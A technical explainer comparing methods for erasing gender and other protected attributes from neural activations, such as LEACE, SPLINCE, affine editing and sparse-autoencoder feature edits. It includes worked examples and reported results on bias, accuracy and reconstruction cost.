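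According to *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, sparse autoencoder features tend to represent "human + male" or "human + female" rather than gender alone, so removing one of them also removes human traits such as hair. Subtracting the female feature from the male one cancels the shared human part and leaves a direction from female to male.

### The difference between group means

The simplest way to find a direction for gender is to subtract one group's mean activation from the other's. Let $\mu_F$ and $\mu_M$ be the means for women and men. The difference and its direction are

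$$\delta = \mu_F - \mu_M, \qquad u = \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|} .$$

To set an activation's component along $u$, which is $u \cdot h$, to a value $c$ for everyone, the edit adds whatever is missing:

$$h' = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u .$$

Because $u$ has length one, $u \cdot h' = u \cdot h + (c - u \cdot h) = c$. The part of $h$ at right angles to $u$ stays the same. The two group means differed only along $u$, so they are now equal for any $c$.

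Plain projection uses $c = 0$, like the "neutralize" step for word embeddings without its rescaling. Affine concept editing uses an average instead, often the midpoint between the groups:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u \cdot \mu_F + u \cdot \mu_M) .$$

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the mean activation is (2.8, 0.9) for men and (3.2, 1.1) for women. The difference between the means is $\delta = (0.4, 0.2)$, and they lie at 2.91 and 3.35 along $u$, the unit vector in that direction. Affine editing moves each mean by 0.22, so they meet at (3.0, 1.0). Plain projection moves both by about 3 units, to (0.2, −0.4), although the gap between them is only 0.45. The later layers may never have received activations from that region in training.

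Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had this problem with Google's Gemma-3 models. Setting the components for race and gender to zero worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because their activations are unusually large. The researchers therefore switched to affine editing, which greatly reduced bias in their hiring tests. Their procedure was as follows:

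1. Run labelled texts through the model and average the activations over all tokens, separately for each group and layer.
2. Subtract one group's mean from the other's, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescale the whole to length one.
3. Compute the midpoint between the two group means along this direction.
4. Whenever the model runs, move every activation to the midpoint, at every token and in every layer, for race and gender together.

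Dividing by the standard deviations helped the Gemma-3 models keep their general abilities, but the edit no longer moves activations exactly along $\delta$, so the group means can still differ afterwards. If the two numbers in the invented example have standard deviations of 1 and 2, about 22% of the gap between the means remains. Editing race and gender at once is also slightly inexact unless the two directions are at right angles. The method may still remove enough of the attribute to change the model's decisions, but it does not guarantee that a linear probe will fail to detect the attribute.

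When nobody knows how the model uses the attribute, the difference in means $\delta$ is the safest direction to edit along, at least if the model uses the attribute linearly. The weight vector of a trained probe is a less safe choice because the later layers may use a different linear rule from the probe's. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved that any linear predictor that beats a constant guess must have weights $\beta$ with $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$. Otherwise its average score would be no higher for women than for men, so it could not help recognise women. Adding a positive multiple of $\delta$ therefore raises the score of every useful linear predictor. For any direction that is not a multiple of $\delta$, some useful predictor's score moves the wrong way.

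### The LEACE theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed exactly what it takes to defeat every linear probe. Activations are linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the attribute $Z$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. (A loss is convex if the average loss over several predictions is never less than the loss of their average.) Their theorem is that activations are linearly guarded if and only if all groups have the same mean:

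$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every group } i .$$

Equal group means are enough to ensure that no linear predictor $w \cdot h + b$ does better than a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss of its average prediction for that group. If the means are equal, this average prediction is $w \cdot \mathbb{E}[h] + b$ in every group, so always guessing that value does at least as well.

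For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats a constant guess under the logistic loss, the usual loss for training probes. With two groups, the best constant guess is the share $p$ of people with $Z = 1$. Small changes to the weights must not reduce the loss, so its slope at $w = 0$ has to be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)\,h] = p\,\mathbb{E}[h] - p\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid Z = 1] = 0 .$$

The mean of the group with $Z = 1$ therefore equals the overall mean, and so does the other group's.

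With two groups, removing only the direction $\delta$ is enough. Zhao and colleagues had to remove many more directions because they chose the ones their probes used. In Belrose and colleagues' tests on biographies, repeatedly removing probe directions did not completely hide gender from a linear probe, but removing one well-chosen direction did.

The theorem is about means, so a nonlinear probe may still recover the attribute from differences in spread or shape. It also applies only to the data used to compute the edit. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe fully trained on that data gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so the score is not evidence that the edit works for new people.

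### The LEACE formula

Many edits equalise the means, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes activations least in expected squared distance, among edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and an added constant:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\, \Pi\, W\,(h - \mu) .$$

The formula works from right to left:

- $h - \mu$ is the activation's deviation from the overall mean $\mu$.
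- $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$ whitens it, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations and $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse wherever one exists. Whitened activations have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations.
- $\Pi$ keeps only the part that lies in the directions correlated with the attribute. There is at most one such direction for two groups and at most $k - 1$ for $k$ groups.
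- $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the edit subtracts the result from $h$.

With two groups and an invertible $\Sigma$, this simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\; \delta .$$

LEACE therefore moves activations along $\delta$, as the simpler method does, but calculates the distance differently. The vector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is proportional to the weights of a linear regression that predicts the attribute, and such a regression gives little weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons.

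The invented example shows the difference when the covariance matrix is $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$, so that the second number has four times the variance of the first, and $\delta$ is still $(0.4, 0.2)$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be an activation's deviations from the overall mean. Orthogonal projection here means the simple method with the overall mean as its target.

| | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
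|---|---|---|
| Multiple of $\delta$ subtracted | $2.00\,x_1 + 1.00\,x_2$ | $2.35\,x_1 + 0.29\,x_2$ |
| Expected squared change due to $x_1$ | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| Expected squared change due to $x_2$ | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.60 | 1.18 |

Both edits equalise the means. Putting $\delta$ into either formula gives a multiple of 1, so each edit subtracts exactly one $\delta$ more from women's activations than from men's on average. Orthogonal projection makes unnecessary changes in response to $x_2$, which varies widely but carries little information about gender. LEACE relies mainly on $x_1$ and changes activations by 26% less. Using zero instead of the mean in both formulas would add about 9.8 to the total for orthogonal projection and 10.8 to the total for LEACE.

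Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that plain projection along $\delta$ is the same as LEACE when activations have a mean of zero and are already whitened. Real activations rarely meet these conditions. The paper also notes that such edits can often be merged into the model's weights, so they need not slow it down.

A smaller change also did less damage in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection. However, the orthogonal projection also set the erased component to zero instead of its mean, so LEACE's whitening may not explain the whole difference.

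Editing one layer with LEACE changes the activations in all later ones, so to edit several layers, Belrose and colleagues fitted the edits in order, running each edited layer before fitting the next. In some models, LEACE made activations grow until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which can't make activations grow, whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance. The blend still equalises the means, because both parts do.

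### Moving one group onto the other

If each person's group is known, the edit can be much smaller. EleutherAI showed that the smallest edit then shifts each group along $\delta$ until its mean reaches the overall mean. With equally sized groups, the size of this edit in the example is only 0.05, compared with 1.18 for LEACE and 0.10 for mean matching, in which Singh and colleagues shift only one group.

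Singh and colleagues also derived a version that matches covariances, so that the two groups have the same spread and the same correlations as well as the same mean. It changes the activations of group $c$ to

$$h' = \mu_{c'} + A\,(h - \mu_c), \qquad A = \Sigma_c^{-1/2} \left( \Sigma_c^{1/2}\, \Sigma_{c'}\, \Sigma_c^{1/2} \right)^{1/2} \Sigma_c^{-1/2} ,$$

where $c'$ is the other group and $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_{c'}$ are the covariance matrices within the groups. For a single number, $A$ is just the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose that a gender feature has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for women, and 4.0 and 1.0 for men. A woman with a value of 1.5 is one standard deviation above her group's mean. Mean matching moves her to 4.5, and covariance matching to 5.0, which is one standard deviation above the men's mean.

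They tested these edits on Bias in Bios with 28 professions, moving men's activations onto women's. A small neural network predicted each person's gender, with 96.8% accuracy, to decide whom to move. They then trained a new classifier for profession on the edited activations. The "gap" below is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognises their true profession, combined over professions as a root mean square:

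| Edit | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: gap | Llama 2 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Mean matching | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

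LEACE and mean matching gave similar results, as one might expect, since both equalise only the means. In BERT and Llama 2 they left most of the gap in place. Matching covariances as well reduced the gap by about 40% in these models and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points. It also broke up clusters of people of the same gender. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours now shared its gender, which is the level expected by chance in this dataset.

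Retraining may be one reason why LEACE had so little effect on BERT. When Belrose and colleagues used it on BERT's activations for the same kind of task, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, while accuracy improved only from 77.3% to 78.1%. Equal means over the whole population do not imply equal means within each profession, so a new classifier can still treat female and male surgeons differently. A task-conditional LEACE proposed by He and colleagues equalises the means separately for each task label.

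### SPLINCE

LEACE ignores the task and may remove much of what a classifier needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition to prevent this. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in some versions of the paper), looks for the matrix $P$ that changes centred activations least while satisfying

$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy} ,$$

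where $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance of the activations with the attribute and $\Sigma_{hy}$ their covariance with the task label. The first condition is linear guardedness. The second means, for a task with two labels, that the difference between the mean activations for the labels stays exactly the same. The solution is

$$P = W^{+} V (U^{\top} V)^{-1} U^{\top} W .$$

As in LEACE, $W$ whitens the activations and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The columns of $U$ span the whitened directions uncorrelated with the attribute. The columns of $V$ span the directions that the edited activations may occupy, which must include those correlated with the task.

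Meeting this condition can require a small or very large change to the activations. If the activations for the two task labels in the example differ by (0, 1) on average, SPLINCE changes activations by 1.25 in expected squared distance, hardly more than LEACE. If they differ by (1, 0), which is close to the gender direction after whitening, the change is 20. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort activations and sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

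They also proved that the choice between these methods sometimes makes no difference. Orthogonal projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all erase the same directions. A linear model retrained on the edited activations makes the same predictions after any of the three, provided that it is trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the training loss has a unique minimum. In the example, each edit leaves only one number per person, a multiple of $x_1 - 2x_2$, and the edits differ only in the direction along which they place it. A retrained model can adjust its weights to any placement, so the reduction from 1.60 to 1.18 would not affect its predictions.

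The placement matters when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model, or when retraining penalises large weights. Holstege and colleagues tested the first case on the last layer of three Llama models with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how stereotypically male it is and another for how male it is by definition (high for *waiter*, low for *waitress*). The table shows what the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied by when each score rises by one unit. Ideally, the stereotype figure would be 1, meaning no effect, and the definition figure would stay high.

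| Edit | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: fact | Llama 2 13B: stereotype | Llama 2 13B: fact | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.84 | 20.20 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.84 | 4.81 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 16.32 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.81 | 33.24 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

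All three edits removed the preference for stereotypes and slightly overcorrected. SPLINCE kept the most factual knowledge, and orthogonal projection kept the least. But SPLINCE strengthened the factual effect well beyond its original level in both Llama 2 models and weakened it in Llama 3. An edit that preserves a covariance exactly can therefore still change the model's behaviour.

### Choosing between features and directions

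The two approaches can also be combined. For each profession, *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes the difference between the mean sparse autoencoder features for men and for women. Comparing female nurses only with male nurses should keep the difference between nurses and engineers out of the gender direction.

| Situation | What to edit | Reason |
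|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which attribute causes the problem | Features | People can read them and may find an unexpected shortcut |
| No group labels or usable proxies exist | Features | People can select them by reading, while a difference in means needs groups |
| The edit should affect only some inputs | Features | Setting a feature to zero changes nothing where it is already inactive, while a direction edit changes nearly every activation |
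| Many features each carry a little of the attribute | A direction | It collects all the small differences in means |
| The autoencoder has a large reconstruction error | A direction | The edit works on the original activation |
| Linear probes must fail | A direction, with LEACE | It equalises the means on the data used to fit it |
| Later layers are fixed and the task label is known | A direction, with LEACE or SPLINCE | SPLINCE protects the task but may distort activations more |
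| Each person's group is known and the law allows its use | All activations of one group, with mean or covariance matching | It keeps differences within the group, or rescales them |
| The relevant features mix the attribute with other properties | A direction built from several features | Subtracting features cancels what they share |

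## Measuring what the edit costs in reconstruction, meaning and accuracy

Ideally, a neutralised activation would differ from the original only in the protected attribute, but in practice every edit changes other things too. How many other things change depends partly on how researchers return the edited features to the network, which they sometimes describe only in an appendix.

### Returning the edited features to the network

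Suppose an editor has changed a sparse autoencoder's feature values from $z$ to $z'$. One option is to decode the new values and pass on the rebuilt activation. The other is to add only the change to the original activation:

$$h'_{\text{rebuilt}} = W_d z' + b_d, \qquad h'_{\text{change}} = h + W_d\,(z' - z) .$$

The two results differ by the reconstruction error $h - \hat{h}$. The first option discards this error for every input, even when the edit changes no features. The second keeps the error, including any information it contains about the protected attribute.

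An invented example shows how much this can matter. Each applicant's activation, measured from the overall mean, has three parts at right angles. The gender feature makes up 4% of the squared length, the other features 76% and the remainder 20%. Women and men differ on average by 3 standard deviations on the gender feature and by 1.5 along one direction in the remainder, while the other features carry no information about gender. The edit sets the gender feature to its overall mean. The table gives the cosine similarity between the new and original activations (1 means they point the same way) and the AUROC of the best linear probe for gender.

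| What the later layers receive | Similarity to the original | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Rebuilt activation | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Original plus the change | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Half original, half rebuilt | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Adding only the change preserves more of the activation, but that includes some gender information. The 0.50 for the rebuilt activation is a best case, because many other features in a real dictionary would also carry a little gender information.

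The last row shows a common compromise, blending. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) contains the formula for it:

$$h' = (1 - \beta)\,h + \beta\,\hat{h} .$$

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses this to shrink the remainder by a factor of $1 - \beta$. But when the rebuilt part contains an edited feature, the blend also restores a share $1 - \beta$ of that feature's original variation. Later layers with fixed weights then receive a weaker gender signal, but a newly trained probe can compensate with larger weights. This is probably why gender was still so easy to predict from the blended CLIP activations in DeBiasLens.

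### What the rebuild loses

A researcher can easily measure how much passing on rebuilt activations worsens a model's predictions by running the model with the autoencoder in place and no feature edited. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the resulting rise in next-token prediction loss for nine language models. The rise ranged from 0.080 nats per token in Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 in Pythia-6.9B, equivalent to increases in perplexity of 8% and 27%. This type of edit therefore makes predictions less accurate on every input, even before it removes any bias.

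A single direction sometimes causes much of the loss. When the researchers removed the direction of greatest variation before the autoencoder and restored it afterwards, the loss in Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other eight models it fell by at most 11%.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear rule could predict about half of the remainder, or error vector, and more than 90% of its length from the original activation. The unpredictable part seemed to contain fewer features that the autoencoder had yet to learn, so the predictable part may contain more, possibly including a missed gender feature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that, on clinical text, autoencoders trained on such text left a smaller error with less linear structure than general-purpose ones did. An autoencoder trained on resumes might likewise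 leave less gender information in the remainder.

Reconstruction can also fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. A common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathbb{E}[h]\|^2} .$$

An autoencoder that always returned the average activation would score 1. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of feature edits in CLIP, the score on a collection of bird photographs was about 1.93, and the edit lowered accuracy on them by 2.95% and 5.84% in two tests. To address this, the researchers skipped the edit for any image whose error exceeded a threshold. In a bias edit, skipping inputs this way could create a new difference between groups. For instance, if the autoencoder had seen few faces of older women in training, it might reconstruct them poorly, and the model would then process them unedited more often than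 other faces. Anyone who uses such a threshold should report the share of skipped inputs for each group.

Researchers studying the features themselves often keep the remainder, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) does in every ablation. Any damage then comes from changing the features and not from imperfect reconstruction.

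### Masking features or projecting them out

Keeping the remainder does not guarantee that the task survives. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers removed gender from CLIP's embeddings of celebrity photographs. They measured gender bias among the top 500 search results, and they measured the cost as worst-group AUROC for hair colour, the lowest value for any combination of gender and hair colour. Their method, Select-and-Project, has four steps:

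1. Choose the 16 of 16,384 features whose values are distributed most differently for women and men.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict gender from these 16 values, taken before the autoencoder sets low ones to zero.
3. Combine the 16 encoder directions $e_j$ into one axis, $v = \sum_j w_j e_j$, where $w_j$ are the regression weights.
4. Remove that axis from every image embedding by plain projection.

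They compared this with removing all 16 directions separately, with using decoder directions instead, and with masking, which subtracts the selected features' contributions from the original embedding. All the edits in this table use the same 16 features:

| Edit | KL divergence | MaxSkew | Worst-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| Masking | 0.061 | 0.263 | 0.528 |
| All 16 decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.299 | 0.652 |
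| All 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.629 |
| One axis from decoder directions | 0.099 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
| One axis from encoder directions | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.752 |

Masking kept the remainder that reconstruction leaves out, but accuracy in classifying hair colour still fell almost to chance in the worst group. Reconstruction error therefore can't explain the loss, which must come from editing the human traits that these features mix with gender. Those traits largely cancel out in a combined axis, so the last two edits did almost no damage, but they also removed less bias.

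Encoder directions probably work better than decoder directions because they determine when a feature responds, while decoder directions determine what it adds to the rebuilt activation. Removing all 16 encoder directions makes the 16 features' responses the same for everyone. Masking doesn't achieve this because a feature's encoder and decoder directions generally differ, and because a feature below its threshold contributes nothing that masking could subtract, even though its response still varies between people.

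The paper's main claim is that Select-and-Project is up to 3.2 times better than conventional use of sparse autoencoders. That figure comes from a comparison with masking features chosen by a linear probe, which raised the KL divergence from 0.114 to 0.260. For the features in the table, masking gave a lower KL divergence than the final method. The main advantage of Select-and-Project is that it preserves accuracy.

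The autoencoder seems to have helped. A gender direction trained on the embeddings without it preserved accuracy just as well (0.754) but raised the KL divergence to 0.146. The researchers attribute the difference to the autoencoder axis being built from only 16 features, which leaves fewer opportunities to pick up accidental correlations. They also tested FairFace, where the KL divergence fell from 0.130 to 0.048, but that dataset has no task labels, so the effect on task accuracy is unknown.

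### SEM

In *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) edit the search query and leave the images unchanged. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on CLIP's embeddings of 8.5 million captions. For each query, their method gives every feature a content score and a bias score.

The content score measures how unusual a feature's value is for this query. It is the share of 328 neutral prompts, such as "A rocky canyon carved by a river", on which the feature is less active:

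$$S_c(j) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[ z_j(q) > z_j(p) \right] ,$$

where $q$ is the query, $P$ the set of neutral prompts, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The bias score uses 20 prompts about each group, such as "A portrait of a man." Let $m_g(j)$ be the median value of feature $j$ over the prompts about group $g$. The score combines $G_g(j)$, the share of neutral prompts on which the feature is below $m_g(j)$, with $R_g(j)$, the same share for prompts about the other groups.

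$$S_b(j) = \max_g \, \min\left( G_g(j),\, R_g(j) \right) .$$

Taking the smaller share excludes features that represent people in general, because a "person" feature is more active for men than for canyons but no more active for men than for women.

The two scores determine a multiplier $M_j$, and the new value lies on the line between the old value and the feature's median $m_j$ over the neutral prompts, or beyond the old value:

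$$M_j = \left( 1 + S_c(j) - S_b(j) \right)^2, \qquad z'_j = M_j z_j + (1 - M_j)\,m_j .$$

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the query is "a photo of a doctor" and that a male feature and a medical feature both have a value of 1.0 and a neutral median of 0.1. If the male feature scores 0.6 for content and 1.0 for bias, $M_j$ is 0.36 and the feature's value falls to 0.42. If the medical feature scores 1.0 for content and 0.2 for bias, $M_j$ is 3.24 and its value rises to 3.02. The method therefore greatly strengthens content as well as weakening bias. It then decodes the new values and passes on the rebuilt embedding without adding back what the reconstruction missed.

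This version is called SEM-b. A second version, SEM-i, needs no prompts about groups. It uses the median over ten paraphrases of the query and sets $M_j = S_c(j)^2$, so every feature that has little relevance to the query moves towards its neutral value. SEM-bi combines the paraphrases with the bias score.

### Two measures of preserved meaning

To measure what survives, Guimard and colleagues wrote three prompts for each of 100 professions, such as "a photo of a doctor", "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor". Let $t_i$ be the unedited embedding of the neutral prompt for profession $i$, and $t'_{i,F}$ and $t'_{i,M}$ the edited embeddings of the female and male versions. Content preservation and bias neutralisation are

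$$\mathrm{CP} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \cos(t'_{i,F}, t_i) + \cos(t'_{i,M}, t_i) \right], \qquad \mathrm{BN} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(t'_{i,F}, t'_{i,M}) .$$

SEM-b scored 0.878 for content preservation, compared with 0.415 for orthogonal projection. The similarity of the female and male versions was 0.956 before editing. SEM-b raised it to 0.974, and projection lowered it to 0.916.

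Neither the neutralisation score nor the preservation score means much on its own. An edit that mapped every query to the same vector would score 1 for neutralisation, and an edit that did nothing would do well on preservation. Even a perfect score on both would not establish fairness, because the reference is the original neutral prompt, and in CLIP the neutral prompts for professions overlap with the male ones. An edit that turned "female doctor" and "male doctor" into exactly the original "doctor" would score 1 on both measures and could still return mostly men.

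The comparison is also less fair to projection than it looks. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* describes projection as making queries orthogonal to the embeddings of prompts about each group, not just to the difference between them. This also removes what the prompts have in common, such as being about a photograph of a person, which can lower the cosine similarity between the two versions without moving them further apart. For example, the vectors (9, 3, 1) and (9, 3, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. Removing the shared first number lowers it to 0.80, although the vectors are as far apart as before. Projecting out only the difference between the female and male averages would be a fairer comparison.

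SEM-b also had an advantage in this test, because Guimard and colleagues calculated the content scores for the gendered prompts from the neutral version. The 0.974 therefore does not describe ordinary use, where a query for "a female doctor" would give the female feature a high content score as well as a high bias score. $M_j$ would then be close to 1, and the method would leave the feature nearly unchanged, which is sensible if the user wants pictures of female doctors.

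*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses a stricter test for cases where the true counterfactual text exists. It steers an activation to the other group, measures the squared distance from the result to the counterfactual text's activation, and compares this with the unedited activation's distance. If the steered activation is further away, the edit has added more error than it removed.

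### Accuracy with SEM and without its parts

Guimard and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy in two classification tasks. In CelebA, CLIP has to recognise blond hair, which is more common in the images of women. In Waterbirds, it has to tell land birds from water birds when the background is misleading. The table shows the results, in per cent, for a smaller and a larger CLIP model. PRISM trains a separate projection for each task and bias, and BendVLM needs labelled images.

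| Method | CelebA, smaller | CelebA, larger | Waterbirds, smaller | Waterbirds, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.2 | 78.0 | 25.0 | 39.6 |
| Orthogonal projection | 60.9 | 78.5 | 28.8 | 47.7 |
| SEM-i | 61.0 | 74.4 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| SEM-b | 70.9 | 82.4 | 43.0 | 63.1 |
| SEM-bi | 71.8 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 68.4 |
| PRISM | 67.9 | 83.5 | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| BendVLM | 68.4 | 76.2 | 24.0 | 42.1 |

The paper reports some results inconsistently. For SEM-bi on Waterbirds, the prose gives 67.6% instead of 68.4%, and for SEM-b, the ablation table gives 62.4% instead of 63.1%. Differences of a point or less between methods should therefore count for little. The gains over no edit are much larger, but editing lowers overall accuracy somewhat. On Waterbirds with the larger model, it fell from 86.2% to 83.5% with SEM-bi.

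Results for image search were more mixed. For stereotyped queries on FairFace with the larger model, projection lowered the KL divergence for gender from 0.114 to 0.034, while SEM-b lowered it only to 0.097. Projection also did better than SEM-b on stereotyped queries in CelebA with both models. BendVLM reached 0.009 or less for gender on FairFace, far below any version of SEM alone. On UTKFace, SEM-b slightly increased racial bias with both models. But SEM-b did make searches more accurate. For hair-colour queries with the smaller model, it raised the share of correct results among the top 500 from 62.9% to 72.8%, compared with 65.9% for projection.

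The ablations suggest that strengthening the content accounts for much of this. Without it, the multiplier is $(1 - S_b)^2$, and the method can only weaken features. On Waterbirds, where the bias features are relevant to the task, worst-group accuracy then fell from 43.3% to 8.1% with the smaller model, far below the 25% without any edit. The share of correct search results also fell, from 72.9% to 64.1%. On CelebA, where the bias features have little to do with the task, worst-group accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.0%, and gender bias in searches fell by more than half.

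Using both parts of the bias score, $G_g$ and $R_g$, matters less. With the larger model, using either one alone gave slightly better results on Waterbirds than combining them, and slightly worse results on CelebA.

One variant of SEM-i leaves out the autoencoder and takes the median of the paraphrases' ordinary embeddings. With the larger model, this lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 74.5% to 55.8%, so the autoencoder clearly helped there. But with the smaller model, the variant did better than SEM-i on Waterbirds (56.3% against 49.8%). It also lowered the KL divergence for race on FairFace from 0.237 to 0.143, while SEM-i lowered it only to 0.170. Some of SEM-i's success in search may therefore come from paraphrasing the query rather than from the autoencoder.

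SEM-b lacks a control that passes the query through the autoencoder without changing any feature. In DeBiasLens, reconstruction error explained nearly all of the reduction in gender skew, so this control is worth running whenever a method passes on reconstructed activations.

### SteerRM and direct suppression

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer the strongest case for editing sparse features instead of whole activations, though the bias it studied concerned formatting, not people. It examined reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Many reward models give higher scores to answers with headings, lists and bold type, whether or not the content is right.

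The researchers had a language model write 500 answers with formatting and the same answers without it. They selected the ten features whose values rose most strongly and consistently with formatting, set them to zero, and passed on the rebuilt activations. They limited the edit to the first ten layers, because the autoencoders came from the base model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers poorly. For comparison, they calculated the average difference $d$ between activations for formatted and plain answers and subtracted it directly:

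$$d = \mathbb{E}\left[ h_{\text{formatted}} - h_{\text{plain}} \right], \qquad h' = h - d .$$

They tested six reward models on pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In the easy pairs the right answer tends to have the better formatting, in the normal pairs both have the same formatting, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer has the better formatting. These are the results for one of the models, Skywork, in per cent:

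| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 70.3 |
| Direct subtraction | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 52.1 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 71.5 |

Across the six models, average accuracy was 66.5% to 70.5% without an edit, 47.6% to 59.5% with direct subtraction and 68.1% to 71.5% with the feature edit. Guessing would give 50%. The feature edit raised accuracy on hard pairs by 7.3 points on average and lowered it on easy pairs by 5.1. Part of the loss on easy pairs is welcome, since the models had been getting some of those right for the wrong reason. Accuracy on normal pairs, where formatting can't help, is the best measure of the edit's harm, and it fell by only one point.

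Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are a prerequisite for removing this bias. Their comparison doesn't support such a strong claim, because the direct method doesn't neutralise formatting. It subtracts the same vector from formatted and plain answers, which leaves the difference between their activations unchanged at that layer. It also pushes plain answers outside their normal range. Since each layer adds its output to its input, subtracting in several layers can remove much the same vector repeatedly. In Skywork and one other model, the edit reversed the preference for formatting instead of cancelling it. A fair test would set the component along $d$ to the same midpoint for every answer, as affine editing does.

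An edit that barely reduces accuracy in one model can reduce it much more in another. When the researchers switched off the ten features they had found in Skywork in Tulu, a reward model with the same architecture, Tulu's accuracy on normal pairs fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Switching off features selected for Tulu itself only lowered it to 73.6%.

### Worse than no edit on UrbanCars

Some edits do so much damage that leaving the bias in place would be better. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on UrbanCars, a set of pictures of city cars and country cars. Each picture also has a city or country background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object usually match the type of car, so a classifier can use either as a shortcut. The worst group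 is the pictures where both are misleading.

The researchers trained the same kind of linear classifier on CLIP's original embeddings and on the edited ones. PRISM, its simpler version PRISM-mini and RoboShot use a language model to suggest what the bias might be, while FairerCLIP requires the user to name it.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Worst group, true shortcuts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
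| None | 81.18% | 38.71% | – |
| PRISM | 61.49% | 3.23% | 17.74% |
| RoboShot | 72.40% | 8.06% | – |
| FairerCLIP | 50.81% | 8.06% | – |
| PRISM-mini | 73.79% | 11.29% | 20.97% |

All the worst-group figures are multiples of 1/62, so that group probably contained 62 pictures, of which the unedited classifier got 24 right (38.71%). With so few pictures, that accuracy has a standard error of about six points, but the drop to between two and seven correct answers after editing is far too large to be chance.

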